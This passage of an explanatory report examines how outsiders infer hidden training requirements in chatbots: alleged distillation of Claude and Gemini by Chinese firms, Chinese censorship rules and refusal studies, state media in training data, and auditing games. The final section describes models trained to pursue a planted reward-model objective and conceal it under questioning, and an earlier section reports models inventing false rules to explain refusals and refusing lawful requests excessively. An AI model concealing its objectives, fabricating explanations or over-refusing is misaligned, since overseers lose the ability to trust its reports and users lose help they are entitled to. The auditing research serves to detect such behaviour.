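Breunig also noted that different models had begun to use the same once-distinctive names, such as "Elara", in fantasy stories. To measure how unusual DeepSeek's change was, Paech would have needed to know how far other companies' models had moved towards Gemini over the same months.

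Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that the original R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had taken in whatever AI-written text was already on the web. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a more specific statement that DeepSeek had trained the base model only on web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Both statements concern models from before the May 2025 update, so they neither confirm nor contradict Paech's conclusion about Gemini.

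US intelligence agencies later included Gemini among the models that Chinese companies had targeted. Even proof that DeepSeek had sent requests to Gemini before May 2025 would not establish that it trained the model on the answers, because it might have used them for testing or for a different model. A record of requests and the change in vocabulary would be much more convincing together than separately, because they would cover both what the company collected and what the model learned.

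### Denials of consciousness

Chatbots from several companies have answered questions about their inner life in similar terms, typically saying that as an AI they have no feelings or consciousness. These matching answers are a more plausible sign of a training requirement than a matching joke is, because developers have reasons to control the answer, such as the risk that users will become attached to a chatbot or believe it is suffering.

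However, a flat denial does not fit the developers' published rules well. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, told them not to claim confidently that they were or were not conscious, and to acknowledge that the question was open to debate if a user pressed the point. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic also treated the question as unresolved and rejected training Claude to confidently deny moral status. These rules would lead both companies' models to express similar uncertainty. If a model from either company flatly denied being conscious, its developer's published rule would not explain the answer, although an older or unpublished rule might.

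Imitation is the main rival explanation. ChatGPT's early denials of consciousness spread widely online, and later developers collected pages that contained them. Lee and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-7B base model often called itself GPT when they gave it a chat format, so pretraining can evidently teach a model how another chatbot describes itself. A model could learn to deny consciousness in the same way. A third possibility is that models learned the denial from older text, because people often wrote that computer programs have no feelings long before chatbots became popular. Two models could then agree on the conventional answer without any special source, as they could on the capital of France.

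Wording and timing can help distinguish these explanations. Another model's use of a distinctive sentence that first appeared in ChatGPT's answers would suggest imitation. A change in one company's models soon after the company revised its rules would suggest a requirement, especially if other companies' models kept the old answer.

No study seems to have tested whether these denials come from a training requirement or from imitation. Researchers could try this with an open model line, first asking base models from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 the same question in the same chat format. If only the later models used the stock denial, imitation would be more likely. Researchers could then search the post-training data for examples of the denial and retrain the model without them. If the retrained model still gave the denial, those examples were not necessary for it. If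 it stopped, post-training was responsible, but researchers would still need the developer's instructions to know whether the developer had included the examples deliberately.

### Evidence from companies' own records

A company that runs a chatbot has records of who sends it requests, which outsiders cannot see. Anthropic based its February 2026 accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on these records. It linked accounts to the companies using IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services.

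| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main evidence for the link | Purposes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Metadata traced accounts to particular researchers | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matched senior employees' public profiles | Reasoning, coding, use of tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans | Coding, use of tools |

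Before MiniMax released the model it was training, Anthropic detected its campaign to collect Claude's answers. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that version within 24 hours. Records like these can establish which model influenced the other, which matching outputs cannot do, because they show that one company collected another's answers before releasing its own model.

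Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported suspected copying of their models. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

In September, Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese companies. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says that a fixed prompt made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer, and that Alibaba turned the results into supervised fine-tuning data that helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. In describing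 the campaign, Anthropic does not explain how it traced the data to those models.

On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

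Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the US government's claims as having no basis in fact or law. TechRadar quotes an earlier denial from the Chinese embassy in Washington, which said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". Musk argued more broadly, in court about xAI, that distillation is normal practice. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to fraudulent accounts and the unauthorised copying of a competitor's model. The dispute is therefore about both what happened and which uses of another company's answers are acceptable.

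The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with the companies it named, and it used its February announcement to argue for controls on advanced chip exports to China. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are a reason to want independent access to the records.

### Gaps between the records and the models

The number of exchanges indicates how much data a company could have trained on. Supervised fine-tuning of the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model used about 2.27 million examples. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be enough for almost six such datasets, while DeepSeek's 150,000 would make up about 7% of one. Even 150,000 exchanges could leave a clear trace, since Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher models of student models trained on only about 1,000 answers. But a developer may discard most of what it collects, and the accused company's training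 data would be the best evidence of how much it kept.

Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. A model trained on those scores could share Claude's preferences but few of its phrases, so a test based on matching text might fail to detect Claude's influence.

Records can also miss a student model or identify the wrong one. Many companies reached Claude through resellers, and Anthropic found that one pool of accounts used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Resellers sometimes save their customers' conversations and sell them. A developer that bought those transcripts could train on Claude's answers without sending it a request, and the records would show only the reseller and its customers.

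Whether a student model inherits its teacher's rules depends on which answers it learns from. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models distilled without authorisation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made a similar claim in April 2026, warning that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". But Lee and colleagues thought that Qwen-Max had absorbed some of Claude's safety training, because it refused role-play the way Claude does. Both could be true of different datasets, since a million coding answers contain few refusals for a student to imitate, while ordinary conversations may contain many.

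DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude on political subjects further complicates the inference. Anthropic saw requests for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and believed DeepSeek wanted them to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, the requirement to avoid them would come from DeepSeek's circumstances and the wording from Claude. An outsider who recognised Claude's style in DeepSeek's answers could correctly identify Claude as the source but be wrong about why DeepSeek's model avoided the subjects.

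Estimates of how much distillation contributed to Chinese models are even less certain. The US agencies called it the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", in a passage that CyberScoop quotes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role across China's AI sector. Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, distillation greatly improved coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The campaigns' data could therefore have helped, but the benefit to a particular model also depends on its other training data and how capable it already was.

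To measure the contribution directly, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, identical except that one learned from Claude's answers, and compare their abilities. Only the accused companies have the data to do this for their own models. A provider could, however, show that a company had trained on particular answers by placing randomly chosen canaries in its replies to suspicious accounts, then looking for them in the company's next model. If the canaries appeared and their unused alternatives did not, the provider would have connected its records to the model's training.

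## Chinese models as a test case with a known requirement

The Chinese government publishes most of what it requires of chatbot providers, so outsiders studying chatbots made in China can start from a known rule. In the cases of suspected copying, they had to guess whether there was one. If outsiders can infer hidden requirements from outputs, they should be able to recover this rule from the models' answers alone and find no sign of it in models whose developers never had to follow it.

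### What the rules demand

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, describes the main provisions. Under Article 4, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, among other things. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before release. The CAC counted 238 services that completed this process in 2024. Violations carry penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

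The Measures also require providers to prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. An operator in California can satisfy SB 243 with a banner outside the model, but a Chinese provider is expected to change the model too.

A government standards committee known as TC260 turned these duties into technical instructions. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) applies to almost every stage of development:

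- Providers must not use a source of training text if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and must filter the text they do use.
- The people who label training examples for safety need written rules covering 31 types of risk.
- When monitoring finds a problem, the provider must correct the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A company that builds on someone else's foundation model must choose one that its developer has filed with the authorities.
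- Providers that file a service should assess it against the document and submit a report. The document has sections on keyword lists and on two banks of test questions, one for generated content and one for refusals.

Some of the 31 risks, such as bias and copyright infringement, would be familiar to developers anywhere. Others concern answers to questions about China's political system and history.

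The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China made most of this a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's output to contain none of the 31 risks. The standard defines this output as what the model produces before any other processing, so a filter that hides bad answers doesn't help the model pass. This is very close to a training requirement in the strict sense. The provider may choose the method, and the standard's examples include optimising the model with a bank of test questions and fine-tuning it on safety data.

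The standard also limits refusals. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit forbidden content, and must answer all others. According to a guide by the website Tech Jack Solutions, the model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions drawn from a bank of at least 500 that it should refuse, and may refuse at most 5% of questions from a second bank of legitimate ones. A model that refused too readily would fail the second test, so the rule should produce a sharp boundary between forbidden and permitted subjects.

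Part of the requirement is harder to see. The same two agencies drafted a companion standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, and issued the final version in April 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had found no public copy of the final text when it published its translation of the draft. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) adds that it is unclear how closely companies follow the standards as they rush to release new models.

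There is some evidence of enforcement. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, which affects what a model learns, and 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive content, which affects what users see. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax also know the rules well, since they all helped draft the 2025 standard.

### Political questions to nine models

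Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events censored on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

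| Model | Origin | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% |
| Llama2-uncensored (2023) | United States | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) and GPT-4o (2025) | United States | 0% |

The models differed in accuracy as well as in refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu acknowledge that such an answer may be a form of censorship or an ordinary fabrication by a model that lacked the information.

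The gap in refusals has at least two possible causes. Developers may have restricted their models to comply with the rules, or the models may have learned from Chinese web text from which censors had already removed the relevant facts. Pan and Xu tested the second explanation by asking the same questions in English. If missing Chinese text were responsible, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the foreign models when questioned in English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models.

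They also looked separately at 30 of the questions on less sensitive subjects, which the government allows people to discuss or on which it publicises its own account. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap between the two groups narrowed. A smaller budget, weaker technology or a different market would probably have affected these questions too.

The second test is weaker evidence against the missing-text explanation, because censors specifically remove sensitive material. A model that had read nothing about a dissident would fail a question about that person and still do well on a less sensitive one. The list of phrases counted as refusals also included "I do not know", so a model that truthfully admitted ignorance could have been counted as refusing. The English test is better evidence, since English text about these subjects is plentiful. But developers decide how much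 of that text to use, and the later technical rules call for filtering training data. A gap in the data may therefore be a result of the requirement rather than an alternative explanation.

The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused much less than the three later Chinese models. This also hints that regulation increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins could explain the difference too. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor but say their study does not establish it as the cause.

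### The same request in a different country

Comparing groups of models can give unstable results. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested four Chinese and four US models on political requests, such as help with rigging an election, and on other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, about 17 gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared.

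Their main test was a within-model experiment, which compares each model only with itself. The requests came from an imaginary ordinary citizen and concerned 18 policy topics, such as pensions and online speech. They varied in three ways:

- The citizen wanted help either with organising other people, for example in a petition or strike, or with research and writing alone.
- The citizen either supported or opposed the government's policy.
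- The events took place in China, in a foreign democracy or in invented towns.

Every activity was lawful and peaceful. When the setting changed, only the names of the places and the word for the government changed with it. This gave 18 × 2 × 2 × 3, or 216, political requests. The results in English were:

| Models | Refusals: China | Refusals: foreign democracy | Refusals: invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
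| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Moving a request from a foreign democracy to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. Moonshot's Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but withheld it for the same petition in Chinese cities and referred the citizen to official channels. The invented towns gave nearly the same result as the foreign ones, so the models were not simply reacting to place names.

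Asking for help with organising raised the Chinese models' refusals by 27.1 points, more than the 15.0 points for opposing the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 41.7% of requests from someone acting alone to criticise it. For non-political events, such as a charity book drive, organising raised refusals by only 8 points.

That order would be surprising if the only rule were "do not criticise the government". It fits earlier research on Chinese social media by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. Liu and colleagues therefore recovered a fairly specific feature of Chinese censorship from the models' behaviour.

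The effect of language is harder to explain. If developers had trained mainly for a Chinese regulator, one would expect the restriction to be clearest in Chinese. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at 29.2 points, but the gap between China and foreign democracies fell by 42.4 points, to about 20. Models avoided an outright refusal by suggesting official channels or giving heavily qualified help in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones. Counting these answers as refusals widened the gap again, but did not remove the difference between the languages.

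A single refusal is only modest evidence that a model's developer is Chinese. The US models refused a request about China but helped with the identical request about a foreign democracy in 22.9% of pairs. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of those about foreign democracies. These published rates imply that they showed the same pattern in between 62% and 76% of pairs, so observing it once gives a likelihood ratio of only about 3 in favour of a Chinese developer.

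Refusing to organise support for a government is more distinctive. The study's regression results imply that US models refused about 8% of these requests and Chinese models 53.7%, a likelihood ratio of almost 7. For organising opposition, the rates were about 22% and 65.7%, again a ratio of about 3. Ordinary concern for protesters' safety could explain a reluctance to help them, but that concern applies less to a rally supporting the government.

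Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these patterns came from pretraining data, post-training, explicit policies or a combination. The models do seem able to make the distinction they fail to apply. When asked in Chinese to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled 95.2% of the solo criticism as not mobilising anyone. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests. The refusal figures also include blocks by providers' own content filters, which the researchers counted as refusals by the model.

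### Blocks outside the model

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues separated the two in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* by recording the traffic between their own browser and five Chinese chatbots. In March 2025, they asked 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each one five times. They decrypted the traffic to compare what a server sent with what the page displayed.

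They found blocks at three points. An input filter stops a question before the chatbot processes it. A second block comes during or after the web search, before the answer begins. An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it, and can interrupt it or remove it from the screen.

The output filters provide the clearest evidence about where a restriction lies. When the researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", its server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page then showed only a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. Qwen's weights had produced the answer, so the restriction must have been in the serving layer.

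The services differed greatly in how many of the 80 questions they blocked at least once:

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

All five companies have the same regulator, yet Baidu blocked about 20 times as many English questions as Doubao, so a shared requirement doesn't necessarily lead to similar blocking rates. Doubao's low rate also doesn't show that it answered the other questions freely, because the model itself, rather than a filter, may have refused them or given approved answers.

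Agreement was greater on the most sensitive subjects. The input filters of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked two questions in both forms of Chinese. One was about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the other was about the meaning of "May 35th", code for 4 June, the date of the crackdown.

An outsider who saw only the text often couldn't have told a filter's message from a model's refusal. DeepSeek's input filter displayed no warning, so its message looked like an ordinary refusal. Repeating a question helps partly to distinguish them. Those four services' input filters blocked the same questions on all five attempts, whereas only 29 of 349 output-blocked questions were blocked every time, because output blocks depended on what the model happened to write. But a model can also refuse consistently, so consistency alone doesn't prove that a filter caused the refusal.

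Ablove and colleagues note that the open-source versions of the models don't have these filters. DeepSeek has released the weights of R1, so researchers can ask a downloaded copy the same questions and see which refusals remain without the website's filters.

Some restrictions are probably in the weights. Kimi's reply about the petition referred to citizens' rights in China, which reads more like something the model wrote than a filter's stock message. Liu and colleagues also found a smaller gap between China and other countries in the two open-weight models they tested, but that result combines Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so Qwen may not account for all of it.

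Researchers could still use the 2025 standard as a natural test. Because it measures output before filtering, companies preparing to meet it had a reason to move restrictions from their filters into their models' weights. Ablove and colleagues made their recordings almost eight months before the standard took effect. If later open Chinese models refused questions that earlier ones had answered, and models from other countries did not change similarly, that would be much better evidence of a training requirement than the present comparisons.

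### State media in the training data of US models

A model can acquire a political slant without any action by its developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that governments already influence chatbots by filling the web with their own text. The paper supports this argument with six studies, the first five about China.

The first study looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. The researchers counted the five-word sequences that the Chinese part of CulturaX shared with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, overlapped heavily with the state material, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents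 that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still collect most of the text.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models could recall the state's phrases. The researchers chose 1,000 sequences of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked the continuation. Two Claude models and three GPT models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They did not complete common phrases from the rest of CulturaX any more often.

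This test was more lenient than Carlini and colleagues' exact matching because it accepted continuations with small differences. The models had probably seen the comparison phrases in training, too. Testing a model known to have been trained without Chinese state media would have shown how many of the state phrases a model can complete by guessing. But the state phrases were less predictable than the common ones, so guessing is a poor explanation for the whole result.

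The third study tested how such text affects a model. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on ordinary documents from CulturaX. They then gave every version the same English fine-tuning and asked it about Chinese politics in Chinese. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents had a similar but weaker effect.

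One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on ordinary documents both said yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy", though nobody had trained it to give that answer to that question. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models, because Llama was trained on the state's articles last, and models tend to better retain the text they were trained on most recently. The researchers describe it as a demonstration of a plausible mechanism.

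If state media influence commercial models in this way, the models' answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. Nine human judges, who did not know which answer was which, found the Chinese one more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When AI models judged the answers, Claude Sonnet rated the Chinese one more favourable 68.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 72.6%, GPT-4o 84.0% and Claude Opus 88.2%. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions written by real users.

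The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Other differences between the countries might contribute to this correlation. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, and base their conclusion on all six studies together.

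A US model can repeat a foreign government's wording even though its developer has no duty to promote it. If DeepSeek and Claude both used one of the scripted phrases, the match would be poor evidence that the same rule applied to both companies, because the phrases, like "vegetative electron microscopy", were on the web for anyone to collect.

This explanation works much better for favourable answers than for refusals. GPT-4o could recall the state's phrases and described China's government more favourably in Chinese, but it refused none of Pan and Xu's 145 questions. The Llama model in the third study also answered the question about autocracy. Training on state media can shape what a model says about a subject, but there is little sign here that it causes refusals. Chinese models may have been trained on much more of this text, so GPT-4o's behaviour doesn't settle whether it causes theirs.

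When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1 with GPT-4o, R1's answer was more favourable to China in tone on 99% of prompts. A filter usually removes answers rather than writing new ones, so this slant probably comes from R1's weights or from a system prompt. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to answer this way, or it may have included a larger share of Chinese text in the training data.

### US models and foreign leaders

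US models also refuse some requests in a way that resembles obedience to foreign law. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from US companies and DeepSeek for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). Researchers in Australia asked the models for flyers and poems criticising governments and their leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer countries.

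*'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an August article for Fortune, gives results for individual models, each of which received five requests for a protest flyer about each leader. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request about Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and Thailand's king, but wrote every flyer about Donald Trump and King Charles. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused every request about Xi and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, but wrote every flyer about Turkey's president, although the Board had classed Turkey as restrictive.

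Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material. This is evidence against an agreement among the companies to enforce other countries' laws, though an outsider could easily infer one from the other models' refusals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro even cited the laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused a flyer about the Thai king. But a company-wide rule should have affected both Gemini models, unless Google applied it to only one.

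The models' own explanations are not reliable evidence either. The Oversight Board found that some models refused to criticise Xi or the Saudi crown prince, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders. The same models criticised Trump or King Charles without mentioning that policy. A model can generate a plausible but false rule to explain a refusal, just as it can name the wrong company as its developer.

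The Board could not determine the cause. Biases in the training data, several kinds of safety training or deliberate restrictions could each produce the pattern. The Board also notes that many AI companies tell users not to break local laws, and a model trained to respect that instruction might apply Thai law to a user in Australia. A training requirement would then be part of the explanation, but it would come from the company's general policy, not from a demand by Thailand. The Board's follow-up article, *An Export We Don't Want*, argues that users' rights suffer whether or not the restriction is deliberate, but the difference matters a great deal to an investigator trying to identify a rule.

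### Inferring the rule without the documents

An investigator who had all these test results but had never heard of the Interim Measures would probably find the filters the best clue. A company that distils another's model may inherit that model's refusals, but not the filter on the other company's website. Four companies had separately built input filters that used different error messages but blocked the same questions about 1989. Web text cannot explain this, because providers add such filters on purpose. The companies might have bought the same list of forbidden words from a contractor, but they would still have needed a reason to buy it. The investigator could reasonably conclude that the companies faced a common demand.

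The investigator would find it harder to work out what the demand was. From the refusals, they might infer a ban on helping anyone organise politically in China, even supporters of the government. The published rules prohibit subversion, separatism and threats to social stability, but under them a model should answer any question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to elicit forbidden content. By that standard, many of the refusals look excessive. DeepSeek even refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse too much because wrongly answering a forbidden question would have worse consequences for them than wrongly refusing a harmless one. An investigator who inferred the rule directly from the models' behaviour would therefore describe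 a stricter rule than the published one.

The investigator might also wrongly apply the conclusion to US companies. Claude and Gemini sometimes refuse requests about China that they would grant about other countries, and the investigator could not tell from their answers that China's rules do not cover their developers. The Chinese models' larger gap between requests about China and requests about other countries would be a reason to treat the two groups differently, but it would not rule out a weaker rule for the US companies.

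Some parts of the requirement cannot be inferred from the models' answers. A model that passes the output test with 91% and one that passes with 99% both comply, so asking more questions would not reveal that the threshold is 90%. The 5% limit on illegal content in data sources, the 31 types of risk and the date on which each rule took effect are also known only from the documents. Without those dates, nobody would have thought to compare ChatGLM with the models that came after August 2023.

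Most importantly, the investigator could not tell from the answers that the rule concerned training. Everything Ablove and colleagues recorded would be consistent with a law about what users may see, which a company could obey with filters alone. Restrictions in the weights would suggest that the companies had trained for them, but the companies might have chosen to because training was cheaper or more reliable than filtering. Only the documents show that the government expects providers to change the model itself. The Interim Measures and TC260's 2024 instructions both call for retraining, and the 2025 standard tests the model's output before any filter acts on it.

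The documents, by contrast, state the duty but not what any company did about it. BaiChuan could have complied mainly by dropping data sources, Baidu by filtering and DeepSeek by fine-tuning. To attribute a particular refusal to the rule, an investigator would need the company's fine-tuning examples, its bank of test questions or the assessment report it submitted when it filed the model.

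## Audits for undisclosed objectives

Investigators of Chinese chatbots can check their inferences against published rules. When nobody has announced a requirement, they have no such check and cannot tell how often their methods work. Researchers therefore run what they call auditing games, in which they train an objective into a model themselves and ask people who don't know the objective to find it.

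### A planted objective and four teams

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to please reward models, the AI judges that score a chatbot's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the process, which they repeated with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B:

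1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to one, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate.
2. They then trained the model to act on most of these biases, leaving five out as a test.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective under questioning.

In the replication, the second stage also made the model act more often on the five biases it had only read about. This suggests it had learned a general objective, not just a list of habits.

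Four teams investigated Marks and colleagues' original model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send requests to the model and did not find the objective.

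That team's position was closest to an outsider's, but a single failure doesn't show how often such a team would fail. The other three teams had both weights and data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when AI agents played the same game, interpretability tools applied to the weights and a search of the training data were both key to winning. One agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents did so in 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

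The original model's text contained information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when the researchers had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a description of an assistant behaving strangely. Both methods almost always failed on the replica after its concealment training.

The replica's unusual habits survived that training. It still gave probabilities as odds and recommended films at the end of unrelated answers. Before the third stage, it attributed the odds to "a bias in the reward models used during our training process". Afterwards, it called them a helpful way to express probabilities. An outsider could notice the habit by comparing its answers with those of ordinary Llama, even if the replica did not disclose the cause. Working out the objective would be much harder, because chocolate in recipes and film recommendations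 seem unrelated to anyone who has not read the invented documents.

Real reward models have odd preferences too. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. Two companies that trained with it could end up with the same strange, unintended habit in their models.

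### Success rates by level of access

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later tested auditing methods on many more models, 56 in all (14 × 2 × 2). Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Researchers taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model to conceal it.

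The concealment training made models confess much less often. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their summary of the benchmark that, before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger form of concealment training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Its average success rates were:

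| Tools available to the agent | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and one special way of prompting, such as writing the start of the model's reply | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same special prompts, with a second AI model generating many varied examples | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and an adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

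Access to a model's internals helped the AuditBench agent less than better prompting did, which seems to contradict the results of Marks and colleagues' game. But the agent couldn't search the training data, and it often used its tools poorly. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The adjustment for honesty also made models admit to faults they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

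The agent's success depended heavily on the type of training. Across all tools, it identified 51.3% of behaviours taught through documents with the weaker concealment, but only 22.2% of those taught through conversations with the stronger concealment. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Developers would probably teach a required answer through example conversations, so the lower figure may better indicate how often an audit would identify a real requirement.

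The agent could also make ten guesses per investigation, and it succeeded if any one was right. An outsider who publicly accused a company of having ten hidden rules would soon lose credibility if nine of the accusations were false.

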